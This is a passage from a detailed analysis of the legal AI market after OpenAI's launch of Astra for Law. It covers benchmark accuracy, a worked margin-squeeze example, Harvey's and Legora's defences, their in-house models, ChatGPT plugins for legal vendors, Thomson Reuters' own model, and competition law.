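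Specialist products have not always been reliable either. Drozdov and colleagues cite two studies of legal AI errors. In one, Magesh and colleagues found that commercial legal research tools gave false or unsupported information on 17 to 33% of queries. The other found that general models invented legal authorities far more often. But both studies tested products that are now several generations old.

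### The work that the tests leave out

OpenAI's September comparison tested Astra for Law only against OpenAI's own model, not against Harvey, Legora, Lexis+ AI or Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel. A firm that uses one of these products cannot tell from the 54% figure whether it would gain or lose by switching.

Scores also vary widely between areas of law. Across all the models on Vals AI's leaderboard, 48.8% of answers on health law were fully correct, compared with 15.9% on family law. Plain GPT-6 Astra scored 77% on health law and 18% on family law. A divorce lawyer is therefore likely to see lower accuracy than the overall average, though the family-law estimates are rough because the test set has only 22 questions in that area.

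Every model also did worse on questions that require reconciling conflicting authorities or comparing states. One example is the question about the engineer who wants to move from Texas to California, which is the sort of question a client would pay a law firm to answer. Simple questions about one statute are easier for both the AI and lawyers.

Vals AI chose questions with objectively correct answers because strict marking requires them. This excludes strategy, negotiation and advice under uncertainty. LAB is closer to a law firm's daily work, but it supplies the relevant documents. In practice, someone has to find them among millions of others, without opening any that are behind an ethical wall. Harvey and Legora sell software for this work, and LAB cannot measure how well it performs.

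None of these tests measures how much time a lawyer saves. Even if 54% of answers are fully correct, a lawyer has to check them all because she doesn't know which ones are. A product that scored slightly lower but made its sources quicker to check might be the better purchase. A law firm could test this by timing its lawyers as they work on the same matters with Astra for Law and with its existing product. As of early December 2026, no firm or law library appears to have published such a trial.

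## Harvey and Legora as customers and rivals of OpenAI

Astra for Law could hurt Harvey and Legora even if it is no better than their products, because OpenAI decides what they pay for its models and when they get them, and it now sells to the same lawyers. LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026) likens the AI labs to a landlord who also wants the tenant's business. But Harvey and Legora buy models from several labs, and OpenAI's startup fund owns part of Harvey. The fund has increased its stake since first investing, according to Business Insider's *Harvey's founders say OpenAI is 'indirectly' its biggest competitor*.

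A supplier that competes with its customers can pressure them through its prices, by giving its own product new features first, by limiting their access, and by using what it learns from their orders.

### How a margin squeeze works

In a margin squeeze, a supplier sets its wholesale and retail prices too close together for an equally efficient customer to compete. The numbers in this example are invented.

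For example, a legal AI company might charge $100 per lawyer a month. It pays a lab $30 of that for model use and spends $50 on everything else, such as engineers, sales and support. If the lab starts selling directly to lawyers at $70 and the company matches that price, the company loses $10 a month on every lawyer. The lab also spends $50 on everything else, but running the model costs it only $10, so it makes $10 a month on every lawyer.

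| Per lawyer per month (invented figures) | Legal AI company at $100 | Legal AI company at $70 | Lab selling directly at $70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $100 | $70 | $70 |
| Model use | $30 | $30 | $10 |
| Everything else | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Profit or loss | $20 | –$10 | $10 |

A squeeze occurs when the retail price minus the wholesale price is less than the other costs of serving a lawyer. Here the difference is $70 – $30 = $40, which is less than the $50 of other costs. The lab could also cause a squeeze by raising its wholesale price instead of cutting its retail price. If both companies charged lawyers $100, any wholesale price above $50 would squeeze the legal AI company.

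A squeeze also reduces the lab's own profit. When the legal AI company serves the customer, the lab earns $20 on the model ($30 − $10). If the lab wins that customer at $70, it earns only $10 after its other costs. If both companies have the same other costs, the lab earns more from a direct sale than a wholesale one only if there is no squeeze. So a lab that squeezes its customers must have another reason, such as a plan to raise prices later or to sell the law firm more products.

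The lab may also expect to lose the wholesale business anyway. If the legal AI company buys only a third of its model use from this lab, the lab earns less than $7 per lawyer as a supplier, and $10 from a direct sale looks attractive. Harvey and Legora both buy from multiple labs, which gives each lab more reason to go after their customers.

There is no evidence so far that OpenAI is squeezing its customers. It has not published a price for Astra for Law, so outsiders cannot calculate the margin, and its price for the general model does not look like a squeeze either. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the testing company Artificial Analysis, which found that GPT-6 Astra costs about as much as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks and less than half as much per task as Claude Fable 5 for the same score. Costs may differ for legal work, but OpenAI is at least competing on price with Anthropic.

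A price rise would still hurt Harvey. In June 2026, Pereyra said in Sourcery's *Harvey Co-Founder & Head of Applied Research on the Token Reckoning* that a single request to draft a document can cost $20, and a review of 100,000 contracts $20,000. He said Harvey processed about 1 trillion tokens in January and was heading for 13 trillion in June. Its annual recurring revenue had just passed $300 million, or about $25 million a month, which is about $1.90 for every million tokens at the June volume.

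Even with a large discount, Harvey could not afford to run most of its tokens through GPT-6 Astra, which lists at $10 per million tokens for new input alone. Much of Harvey's token total must come from cheaper processing, such as small models, repeated text, and embeddings (lists of numbers that let software find passages with similar meanings). Pereyra thinks Harvey is the largest buyer of embeddings at some labs. The expensive models probably handle a small share of the tokens but account for a large share of the bill, and Harvey has little room to absorb an increase in their prices.

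### Features, access and information

OpenAI did not withhold the general model from its API customers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that, after a limited first release, OpenAI promised GPT-6 Astra to paying ChatGPT users and API developers at the same time, "in the coming days". Harvey seems to have had it even earlier, since Grupen described the results of Harvey's "early testing" when the model came out.

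OpenAI gave the legal additions to its own ChatGPT customers first, but the delay has probably not harmed Harvey and Legora much. A delay would matter more if OpenAI trained a model to do contract work much better, perhaps using the tasks it is developing with Ironclad, and kept that model in ChatGPT for six months. There is no sign that it plans to do this. OpenAI presented Astra for Law as a foundation for legal technology companies as well as law firms, and it earns money from both.

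A lab can also restrict a customer's access to its models. In 2025, Anthropic sharply reduced the coding company Windsurf's access to Claude. OpenAI is not known to have restricted Harvey or Legora, but it also has less drastic means of control. It has to approve each API customer that wants zero data retention, and a legal AI company without it would struggle to reassure law firms. OpenAI could also serve ChatGPT users first if computing power were short.

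InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Astra for Coding and Computer Use* (2026) reported that the model is also available through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. That would help Harvey and Legora during an outage or a shortage at OpenAI. It would help less if OpenAI decided to stop supplying them, because the clouds sell the model under agreements with OpenAI. But cutting off Harvey and Legora would reduce OpenAI's revenue, damage its investment in Harvey, and lead other software companies that build on its API to look for another supplier.

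The remaining worry is what OpenAI learns as a supplier. Its stated policy is not to train models on API customers' data unless they agree. But even with zero data retention, OpenAI has to count tokens for billing, so it knows how much each customer uses, which models the customer prefers and how fast usage is growing. Any supplier would infer from a jump in usage like Harvey's in the first half of 2026 that lawyers had started to use AI heavily, although OpenAI can also learn this from Harvey's revenue announcements.

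Details of what lawyers ask for and which answers they reject would be far more useful for designing a competing product. There is no evidence that OpenAI has taken these details from Harvey's or Legora's traffic, and it has easier ways to get them. Law firms are testing Astra for Law, Ironclad is supplying contract tasks, and Harvey has published more than 1,200 tasks. Pereyra admitted to Sourcery that publishing the benchmark carried some risk, since one lab's model might turn out to be the best. As a shareholder, OpenAI may also see some of Harvey's accounts, but the terms of its investment are not public.

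### Switching between labs

Harvey's first defence is to buy models from several labs. It already routes each task to the cheapest model that can do it well enough, according to The Next Web's *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation*. Speed also affects the choice. Grupen told Sourcery that versions of Gemini Flash, a smaller Google model, finish legal tasks about seven times faster than some frontier models.

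In the invented example, a legal AI company that matches the lab's $70 price needs to cut its model costs from $30 to $20 to break even. Many labs sell models of similar quality, so savings of that size are plausible for at least some of the work.

Pereyra says that law firms need several labs' models anyway because of conflicts between clients. If a firm that used only Claude wanted to represent OpenAI, OpenAI would not let it send the company's confidential papers to Anthropic's model. A firm that used only ChatGPT would have the same problem representing Anthropic. Harvey can offer such firms one product that uses a different model for each client.

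This is a good argument for large firms that act for technology companies, and no lab can easily make it for its own product. But most law firms do not have OpenAI or Anthropic as a client. Those that do could buy both ChatGPT and Claude, although they would have to set up access rules twice and their lawyers would have to learn two products.

A more serious limitation of switching is that it restrains what any one lab can charge Harvey for a model, but not how cheaply the labs can sell to lawyers. Anthropic and Google also have legal products, so if Harvey moves its business away from OpenAI, it will mostly be paying another competitor. A price war between the labs for law firms would push down what Harvey and Legora can charge, even if every lab kept its API prices the same.

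Pereyra compares the labs to cloud providers. Snowflake, Databricks and Datadog built large software businesses on rented cloud computing while competing with those providers' own products. That is encouraging for Harvey and Legora, but the cloud mostly gave those companies computing power and storage to turn into a product. A frontier model can write a legal memo itself, so Harvey and Legora have less to add than Snowflake had.

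### Models of their own

On 9 September 2026, eight days before the launch of Astra for Law, Harvey (2026) announced a new funding round and promised to help legal teams "own their intelligence". This means taking an open-weight model, training it further for legal work or on one firm's knowledge, and running it without paying a frontier lab per token. According to *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026), Weinberg said the money would go into people and computing, including the successors to Tenet, Harvey's first model of this kind.

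Training improved Tenet's quality but did not reduce its cost per task, which Harvey describes as stable compared with the untrained Kimi K3. Harvey's more specialised models could bring larger savings. One of them, a trained version of GLM-5.2, another open model, is used in Review Table, a Harvey product that answers the same questions about up to 10,000 documents and puts the answers in a grid. In Harvey's tests, the trained model's answers scored 3.6 points higher than those of the best alternatives and its citations 12.1 points higher, at about a tenth of the cost per cell.

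A model that has never seen a firm's files has to search them from scratch for each question. In another experiment, Harvey and a partner, Engram, had a small open model study an archive of invented client matters in advance and take notes. The model then found relevant past matters about as well as frontier models, and each query cost 90% less.

If the legal AI company in the example moved half of its model use to a model that cost a tenth as much, its monthly model bill per lawyer would fall from $30 to $16.50 ($15 + $1.50). It could then match the lab's $70 price and still earn $3.50. So this defence could defeat a squeeze if the savings in Harvey's tests carry over to real client work. Those tests used synthetic and public documents, and in early September Harvey was still preparing to move the research into its product.

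Training a model like Tenet is not especially expensive for a company of Harvey's size. Harvey used about 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months, which would cost about $1.1 million at an assumed rental price of $5 per chip per hour. That is less than 0.3% of Harvey's annual recurring revenue of more than $400 million. The lawyers who wrote and checked the training tasks probably cost more. Harvey can therefore afford to train a new model whenever a better open model appears, so it is less likely to be stuck with an outdated one, as it was after its 2024 project with OpenAI.

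But it still needs someone to release those open models. Moonshot released the base model for Tenet under a licence with a condition that may apply to Harvey. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* reports that companies offering the model as a service need a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue passes $20 million in any 12 months. Some clients may also object to a Chinese model on principle, even though a company can run downloaded weights on its own servers without sending data to China.

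The same article claims that Harvey "has stopped renting the thing its business depends on". This is an exaggeration, because Harvey was still using GPT-6 Astra to draft documents later in September. For now, Harvey's own models mainly give it a better bargaining position and a cheaper way to do some high-volume work.

It is less clear what a law firm would own. Harvey used no customer data to train Tenet or the specialised models, but The Next Web reports that Harvey also fine-tunes models on historical documents that law firms provide. Both can be true if Harvey trains those models separately for the firms that supply the documents. A firm might well prefer such a model to sending its best work to a lab. But if the firm owned the model and could run it anywhere, it could also take the model to another vendor, so Harvey would have to keep the customer through its software and service. Legora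 is not known to have trained a comparable model, so it relies more on switching between labs and on the rest of its product.

### Selling what a model lacks

Legora's Max Junestrand announced that "legal AI is dead" as he introduced Legora aOS at London's Royal Opera House on 7 May 2026. The company calls aOS an agentic operating system. It is meant to bring together, in one place, documents, communication and AI agents, which use software to carry out tasks in several steps.

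In *Legal AI is dead. Long live Legal AI?*, Lambert of the research company RSGI describes the demonstration. Legora showed agents that watch for new regulations worldwide, and a single command that turned a stack of documents into diagrams of a corporate group's structure. It also had aOS write task lists and review documents for a corporate acquisition. Lambert thought a lawyer could use it to build a client a custom regulatory tracker in about a minute. Such trackers had been law firms' most common first project with generative AI.

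A frontier model with the right tools could also do most of the work that impressed the audience, including reading a stack of documents and drawing a diagram. Legora's advantage is more likely to be in the duller parts of its product, such as access controls and passing an agent's work to the right colleague.

Harvey has been building similar tools. Its *Release Notes* (2026) for 13 May describe better controls over who can see shared material and new statistics on how teams and clients use a Space, Harvey's name for a shared workspace. Another new feature lets lawyers build a workflow by describing it in conversation. If a firm's clients also work in its Spaces, the firm has to move those clients too when it changes vendors.

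In *Harvey's strategic evolution*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins argue that Harvey got into law firms because it spent early on security, administration and the separation of client matters. They quote a partner at the investment firm a16z as saying, "Nobody gets fired for buying Harvey." a16z is an investor in Harvey, so the remark is partly a sales pitch, but it does describe how cautious organisations buy software. Roberts and Wilkins had not used Harvey, and they do not claim to know whether companies like it can hold their position as the AI labs move into law.

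OpenAI was behind on these features in September, when it was still working out ethical walls and client permissions with Latham & Watkins. That gives Harvey and Legora some time, but building them is ordinary software engineering that OpenAI can do.

People may be harder to add quickly. By February 2025, Harvey had many former law-firm and in-house lawyers explaining to its engineers how to produce each kind of document, Fortune (2025) reported. Asplund estimated that about a tenth of Harvey's team were former lawyers who helped customers use the product. In March 2026, Harvey said it would spend part of a new funding round on more legal engineers embedded with customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Legal AI Startup Harvey Raises Funds at $11 Billion Valuation* (2026). A law firm with 2,000 lawyers who have never used AI for a court filing needs this kind of help more than a slightly better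 model.

In the example, workspaces, permissions and trainers are part of the $50 that the legal AI company spends on top of the model, so they protect the company only if customers will pay extra for them. Its costs are $80, so it has to charge at least $10 more than a lab that sells at $70. Many large firms would probably pay the extra $10, since a lawyer who bills several hundred dollars an hour only has to save a few minutes a month to cover it. Small firms and in-house departments with tight budgets are less certain to pay it.

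### Two products called Intake

Harvey and Legora have both been moving towards serving in-house legal departments. Law360's *Harvey And Legora Debut Rival 'Intake' Tools On Same Day* reported that each announced a product for them called Intake on 14 October 2026, though LawFuel dated the announcements a day apart. An intake tool handles requests to the legal department from the rest of the company, such as a salesperson's request for a confidentiality agreement.

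LawFuel's *Harvey and Legora Launch the Same Product, Under the Same Name* (2026) explains how the two Intake products differ. With Legora's version, a salesperson makes a request by mentioning Legora in the workplace chat program Slack. An agent asks for any missing information, opens a task and prepares a first draft from the legal department's playbooks, and a lawyer reviews the draft before it goes back to the salesperson. Harvey's version also collects requests from the tools that employees already use, then runs an agent that the legal department has approved and brings in a lawyer when necessary. Contract requests go to another Harvey product, where the salesperson can follow their progress without a paid Harvey account. Legora's version was available immediately, while Harvey planned to begin early access that month.

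These products make sense as a defence, because if hundreds of employees send their requests through Harvey, replacing it becomes a project for the whole company. The market is already large. Harvey said it had more than 1,600 in-house customers, and Legora said corporate legal departments made up about half of its UK clients.

But OpenAI is well placed to compete here. Many employees already have ChatGPT open at work, and since November their companies' lawyers have been able to request Astra for Law through ChatGPT Enterprise. An intake tool in ChatGPT would be an obvious next step. Two rivals also arrived at the same product, and even the same name, at the same time, which suggests that such features will not stay unique for long. The products were probably in development before 17 September, so they are better evidence of both companies' existing plans than of a response to Astra for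 Law.

### What their leaders have said

Before OpenAI had a legal product, Harvey co-founder Weinberg told Business Insider, "Our largest competitor is by far, indirectly, OpenAI." He meant that Harvey had to offer lawyers much more than whatever general product OpenAI released. Harvey had then raised a little over $800 million, which places the interview before its 2026 funding rounds. OpenAI has competed with Harvey directly since September.

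By June 2026 Pereyra was describing the labs as partners. He told Sourcery that Harvey wanted to work with all of them to make their models good at general legal work, and then to help law firms build systems on their own data. In September Weinberg said that "All software companies need to turn into AI companies, full stop", and that training models would be part of the change. The two views are compatible because Harvey is happy to use the labs' models but does not want to depend on them for everything.

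Both companies endorsed GPT-6 Astra when it came out in early September. Grupen praised its drafting, and OpenAI published a post with Percevale Perks, a legal engineer at Legora, about the test in which the model checked draft accounts against 41 documents. Artificial Lawyer reported that Astra completed about 50 more checks than the previous model and still got right every check that the previous model had.

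Pereyra added his own endorsement of the model in a customer story that OpenAI published on 23 September, six days after it launched Astra for Law. He said that Harvey could now give the model more background and get better-organised documents from it. The story does not mention Astra for Law, and the leaders of Harvey and Legora do not appear to have said publicly what they think of it.

This praise is not strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra is good at law or that relations with OpenAI are friendly. OpenAI chose which comments to publish on its site. Harvey and Legora get publicity from them, and have reason to stay on good terms with a supplier that decides who can try its models early. They also benefit from telling law firms that they have the latest model. Weinberg's remark about competition deserves more weight because it was less convenient to make.

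Harvey and Legora's silence about Astra for Law is hard to interpret, because a chief executive who criticised it would annoy a supplier and draw attention to a rival. Harvey's spending is more informative. The company was investing in its own models before the launch, so Astra for Law cannot have been the original reason, but OpenAI's hiring of Boehmig in June and Anthropic's legal products may have helped persuade investors that the spending was necessary.

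### Whether competition law would help

If OpenAI did squeeze Harvey and Legora, their legal position would depend on where it happened. The European Union's Court of Justice recognised margin squeeze as an abuse in its own right in its 2011 *TeliaSonera* ruling. TeliaSonera owned Sweden's telephone network and sold broadband to households, while also selling wholesale access to competing providers. The court held that a dominant company can break EU law if the gap between its wholesale and retail prices is too small to cover its own costs of serving retail customers and this could keep equally efficient competitors out of the market.

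The lab in the invented example would fail that price test. If the lab charged its own legal product the $30 wholesale price, that product would lose $10 per lawyer at a retail price of $70.

The US Supreme Court took a different view in *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), another case about broadband. It held that if a company has no duty under antitrust law to supply its competitors, they cannot sue merely because the margin between its wholesale and retail prices is too small. They would have to show that the retail price is predatory, which means that it is below cost and that the company is likely to recover its losses later by raising prices. The lab in the example charges $70 and has costs of $60, so its price is not predatory and the claim would fail. American courts seldom find a duty to supply. A rival would have the best chance of establishing one if OpenAI gave up a profitable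 supply relationship just to harm it, so cutting Harvey off would be legally riskier than squeezing its margin.

Even in Europe, Harvey or Legora would first have to prove that OpenAI is dominant. EU courts usually presume dominance when a company has held at least half of a market for some time. The relevant market would probably be models that software companies can use for legal work, rather than consumer chatbots, where OpenAI has a large share. Anthropic, Google and Meta all sell models that do about as well as OpenAI's on Vals AI's research test, and Moonshot gives its weights away. Harvey's success in switching between them would be evidence that OpenAI is not dominant. In any case, OpenAI has so far launched Astra for Law only in the United States, where *linkLine* applies.

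## Software vendors and legal publishers that connect to ChatGPT

Astra for Law threatens most legal software vendors less than it threatens Harvey and Legora, because these vendors hold data that a model cannot generate, such as a law firm's files or the evidence in a lawsuit. OpenAI also needs these vendors, because ChatGPT cannot answer questions about a contract it cannot open. When OpenAI launched Astra for Law, it also released 26 plugins that partners built. Plugins let ChatGPT search or act in other companies' software. A plugin makes a vendor's data more useful to lawyers who work in ChatGPT, but it also gives those lawyers less reason to open the vendor's own product.

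### How a plugin works

Suppose a lawyer wants to know what liability caps a client has accepted in its recent services agreements, and her firm keeps its files in iManage. The firm has switched on the iManage plugin, and she has signed in to iManage from ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can send requests in her name. iManage's server gives ChatGPT a list of available tools, with a short description of each tool and the inputs it takes. When the lawyer types her question, the model picks a search tool and fills in the client's name and the document type.

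The server checks which files the lawyer may open, leaves out anything behind an ethical wall, and sends back the matching text. The model reads the text, may search again, and writes an answer in the chat. iManage runs the search and enforces the firm's rules, but the lawyer never sees its screen.

These requests follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024. It defines how an AI product finds and calls the tools a server offers. Without a common standard, a vendor would have to build a separate connection to each AI product. iManage lists Harvey, Legora, Microsoft Copilot, Claude and ChatGPT Enterprise among the tools that work with its platform, so it does not need to guess which lawyers will prefer.

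iManage also promises that nothing leaves its system. That can only be true of the library as a whole, because the passages that answer the lawyer's question have to reach OpenAI's model. They then become part of a conversation that ChatGPT Enterprise may store. If a client has forbidden the use of AI on its documents, the firm has to block those files from the plugin as well.

Each vendor decides which tools to offer, and the competitors Relativity and Everlaw have chosen very differently. Both sell e-discovery software, which lawyers use to search the emails, chats and other records that come up in a lawsuit. *Everlaw Brings Frontier AI Closer to the Evidence with ChatGPT Plugin* (Sullivan, 2026) describes how a lawyer can ask ChatGPT what the evidence contains about a person, company or event. The answers link to the supporting documents, and ChatGPT can see only what the lawyer could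 see by logging in to Everlaw.

Relativity's connection to ChatGPT, described in its *The Model Context Protocol*, is much narrower. A legal team can use ChatGPT to set up a workspace for a new case, change who has access to it, and get usage reports. Relativity's audit log records each action under the name of the user who made the connection. The team must still analyze the evidence in Relativity's own product, which the company justifies by the risks of moving sensitive data. Relativity also has a commercial reason, because a plugin that let ChatGPT answer questions about the evidence would compete with claiR, its own conversational assistant for lawyers. According to Relativity's *Newsroom*, the company is giving law firms such as Skadden and Latham & Watkins early access to claiR.

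### The vendors at the launch

OpenAI named only four of the vendors behind the 26 plugins: Harvey, iManage, Legora and Thomson Reuters. Ambrogi (2026) wrote in *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal* that OpenAI did not answer his request for the full list, so he started his own from what vendors sent him, which added twelve names. UniCourt, which sells court records, announced a plugin a day after the launch, though that plugin may not be one of the 26.

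| What the vendor holds or sells | Vendors |
|---|---|
| A law firm's documents | iManage, NetDocuments |
| Evidence in lawsuits | Relativity, Everlaw |
| A company's contracts | Ironclad |
| Law and court records | Thomson Reuters, Clio (Vincent), Descrybe, UniCourt, CourtListener |
| Records of a firm's clients, time and experience | Intapp, Laurel, Litera |
| Search across a firm's documents | DeepJudge |
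| General legal AI products | Harvey, Legora |
| Legal help for consumers and small businesses | LegalZoom |

Some of these plugins can change records as well as read them. Intapp's lets a user create and update entries in its system. Clio's plugin for its research assistant, Vincent, works in Codex.

Riley reported that lawyers and legal engineers who do not work for the vendors built another nine plugins containing 47 custom skills. A skill is a packaged set of instructions for one kind of task. Harvey and Legora also sell ready-made workflows, so free skills like these compete with them more directly than a link to a document store does.

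### What a vendor gains and loses

Juro, which sells contract management software, connected to ChatGPT in 2025. In Legal IT Professionals' *Juro launches first-of-its-kind integration with ChatGPT* (2025), Juro's chief executive, Richard Mabey, cited a company report in which more than 90% of in-house lawyers used general AI tools, and concluded that legal products need to fit into those tools. Even if Juro's figure is too high, a vendor gains little by staying out of a program its customers have open all day. A lawyer drafting in ChatGPT is also more likely to look up an old contract if she does not have to switch programs.

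Plugins are also a cheap way for a small vendor to reach customers. Descrybe, a research company in Boston, announced on 2 July that its tools were available in ChatGPT's app directory (Descrybe, 2026). It added Microsoft Copilot two months later and launched a plugin for ChatGPT Enterprise on 17 September (Descrybe, 2026). A company that small could hardly have put its own software on so many lawyers' computers in one summer.

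The drawback is that the vendor loses the lawyer's attention. Many vendors now sell their own AI assistants, and a lawyer who asks ChatGPT her questions has little use for a second one. The vendor also learns less about her work, because it receives the model's search request, not her question or the memo she wrote with the result. The vendor becomes easier to replace, too. OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT* describes a feature that combines information from several connected programs in one answer, and a lawyer who reads such an answer may not notice or care which database a fact came from.

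Anthropic released its own legal connectors in May 2026. In *Anthropic Goes All In on Legal*, Ambrogi (2026) thought vendors were betting that it was better to be inside a lab's ecosystem than outside it. He left open whether they were right, especially if they sell the same workflows as the lab.

Very few figures are available to settle this. The most useful comes from Midpage, a small case-law research company. Midpage's *Release* reports that about a month after the company launched a Claude plugin in early February, roughly a third of its users were doing research through it. Midpage was pleased with the figure, which suggests that lawyers find such links useful. But it also means that these users had moved some of their research to another company's product within a month. Midpage did not report whether they did more research in total or whether the plugin brought in new subscribers.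 OpenAI and its launch partners are not known to have published usage figures for the legal plugins.

It is also not known whether OpenAI pays the vendors or charges them for a place in ChatGPT. In the short run, plugins protect the vendors' income, because a plugin that acts under a lawyer's own permissions requires her to have an account with the vendor. The risk comes when contracts are up for renewal, because a customer may ask for a discount if its lawyers no longer use the vendor's screens or AI assistant.

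A vendor could better resist that demand if customers would still need it even if nobody ever opened its product. A law firm would still need iManage or NetDocuments, because they hold its files and the rules about who may see them, and moving millions of documents is slow and risky. Relativity and Everlaw are in a similar position, because e-discovery companies usually charge mostly by the amount of data they store, so they earn about the same whether a lawyer searches it in the company's software or through ChatGPT.

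Ironclad is somewhere in between, because its customers keep their contracts there but also pay for the screens on which employees request, route and approve them. If the agents that OpenAI and Ironclad are training together can do that work, Ironclad's records and approval rules will matter more than its screens.

DeepJudge is more exposed because it searches documents that other companies store, and ChatGPT can now search some of those stores itself. To remain useful, DeepJudge has to find things that iManage's own search misses or search several systems at once. Harvey and Legora have the most to lose from offering a ChatGPT plugin, because a large part of what they sell is the interface lawyers use to work with AI. A firm whose lawyers mostly reach Harvey through ChatGPT would soon question paying for both.

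### Thomson Reuters and its own model

Thomson Reuters has more to protect than the other vendors, and it was cautious in connecting its products to ChatGPT. At the launch, it was bringing information about client matters into ChatGPT from HighQ, its software for sharing files and managing work with clients. It also previewed a connector for CoCounsel Legal, its AI assistant. The connector would presumably let ChatGPT send CoCounsel a research question and receive its answer. Thomson Reuters would then keep the research in its own product and could charge for it.

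Joel Hron, chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, told Riley that "the value is not in connectivity alone". He argued that lawyers also need reliable information, the background to the matter, tools made for legal work, and proper controls. Thomson Reuters sells all of these, so it has a commercial interest in his argument, though that does not make the argument wrong.

Thomson Reuters also wants other vendors to connect to CoCounsel. *Building a Legal AI Partner Ecosystem on Standards the Profession Demands* (Speroni, 2026) describes links from CoCounsel Legal to other companies' tools for managing transactions, analysing cases and searching a firm's knowledge. *Making legal AI work with the systems firms already trust* (Ashraf, 2026) announces a wider agreement with iManage that covers both CoCounsel Legal and HighQ. Thomson Reuters is therefore competing with ChatGPT to be the program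 lawyers work in, while also supplying ChatGPT.

On 24 August 2026, less than a month before Astra for Law, Thomson Reuters launched its own language model, Thomson 1.0 (Thomson Reuters, 2026). Kardos-Nyheim (2026) explains in *How we built Thomson* that both Thomson Reuters and its customers were worried about depending on another company's technology and prices. He founded Safe Sign Technologies, a startup that Thomson Reuters bought in 2024 and whose team later built the model.

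Thomson Reuters built its model from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Researchers at its joint laboratory with Imperial College London first retrained Qwen3.5 to change its values. The finished model scored 97.3% on a test of political neutrality, up from 51.5% for Qwen3.5, and this may reassure clients who distrust Chinese models. Thomson Reuters then trained the model on less than a tenth of its own content, including material from Westlaw. Senior lawyers spent months listing what a good answer to a hard research question must contain, and other lawyers spent thousands of hours choosing between the model's answers.

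Chen, Parker and colleagues estimate in *Thomson* that the final training run cost less than $450,000 in computing and the whole project about $40 million. They compared the larger version of the model with the model it was built from and with models from the frontier labs. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Test | Thomson 1.0 | Qwen3.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
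| Average of ten legal tests | 78.4 | 73.3 | 78.3 | 76.5 |
| Long legal research tasks | 88.9 | 87.3 | 90.8 | 85.9 |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 85.7 | 70.6 | 86.9 | 76.1 |

The scores on Harvey's benchmark are far higher than those under all-or-nothing marking, so they must give credit for partly finished tasks.

Thomson Reuters cites its results as evidence that training on its content achieves more than giving a general model access to that content. If training adds a lot, the company has a product that no plugin can reproduce. If access is enough, a lab's model with a link to Westlaw would do as well as anything Thomson Reuters can build, and the company would be better off as a well-paid supplier of content.

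Kardos-Nyheim's main evidence is a factuality test, which measures the share of a report's claims that its cited sources support. Thomson scored 0.83, and two leading general models scored 0.65 and 0.68. But the whole difference could be due to Westlaw, because Thomson searched Westlaw and Practical Law, the company's library of practical guidance, while the other two searched the open web.

The research tasks in the table are a fairer comparison because Chen and colleagues gave every model the same tools. On these tasks, all of the training raised the score by only 1.6 points, and Claude Opus 4.8 was still ahead. Similarly, when Jonathan Choi, a law professor at Washington University, put hard corporate tax questions to Thomson, ChatGPT and Claude, all three answered correctly. He preferred Thomson largely because it linked to treatises, and those links depend on the publisher's library.

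Training helped much more on Harvey's benchmark, which tests work on a client's documents, raising the score by 15 points. Thomson Reuters also seems to have concluded that training helps more with this kind of work, since its first use for the model is Tabular Analysis, a part of CoCounsel Legal for reviewing large sets of documents. Harvey uses one of its own trained models for the same kind of work.

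Chen and colleagues also asked experts to choose between answers. On legal questions, the experts preferred Thomson's answer 57% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol's 33% of the time. Such preferences can reflect an answer's length and style, as they did when lawyers compared Harvey's custom model with GPT-4. All these comparisons predate GPT-6 Astra.

Hron told SiliconANGLE that the model "needs to set the frontier of intelligence for legal", which he sees as a different job from the AI labs'. On these results, it roughly matches the summer's frontier models at a low cost. That is useful for bargaining with the labs and for cheap document review, but Westlaw's content still looks like the company's stronger asset.

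Thomson Reuters still depends on the AI labs. CoCounsel uses other companies' models where they do better, and Goodman reported in July that Thomson Reuters had rebuilt it with Anthropic's software kit for agents. The company might also start selling its model, Thomson. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* describes Thomson as available only to business customers, at an undisclosed price, and in November the chief executive, Steve Hasker, said that talks with customers about commercial uses were continuing.

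Thomson Reuters' accounts contain no sign of damage so far, though it is too early to expect any. Thomson Reuters (2026) reported on 3 November that third-quarter revenue from legal professionals had risen 9% to $788 million. But the quarter ended only 13 days after Astra for Law launched, and most of the company's revenue comes from subscriptions and other recurring sales. The company also left its growth forecast for its three main divisions unchanged, which is slightly stronger evidence because its managers had by then had six weeks to hear from worried or departing customers.

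### Free case law and the small research companies

Small legal research companies do not have annotations like Westlaw's to offer customers. Some mainly sold a cheaper or more convenient way to search court decisions, and the Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener, now provides those decisions to several of the leading AI assistants.

In May, the Free Law Project released an MCP connector that lets an AI assistant search its case law, federal court filings, oral argument transcripts and data on judges. O'Diah (2026) argues in *CourtListener is now available inside Claude* that legal information is everywhere, but using it has always taken expertise or an expensive subscription. The connector proved so popular that in July the director, Michael Lissner, doubled everyone's allowance for 30 days. Lissner (2026) wrote in *For 30 Days, We're Doubling Free and Member Access* that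 wider use brings the organisation closer to its goal of making the law accessible.

OpenAI does not have exclusive access to this material. Whiston (2026) announced in August that Google's legal product could use it too, in *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise*. The plugin for ChatGPT Enterprise came later, according to Free Law Project's *Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone with a CourtListener account can use the connector for free up to a limit. Heavier use requires a membership or a commercial agreement, according to Free Law Project's *Using the CourtListener MCP in Claude, ChatGPT, and Other AI Assistants*. Whether OpenAI pays for the case law in its own legal search index, and how much, is not public.

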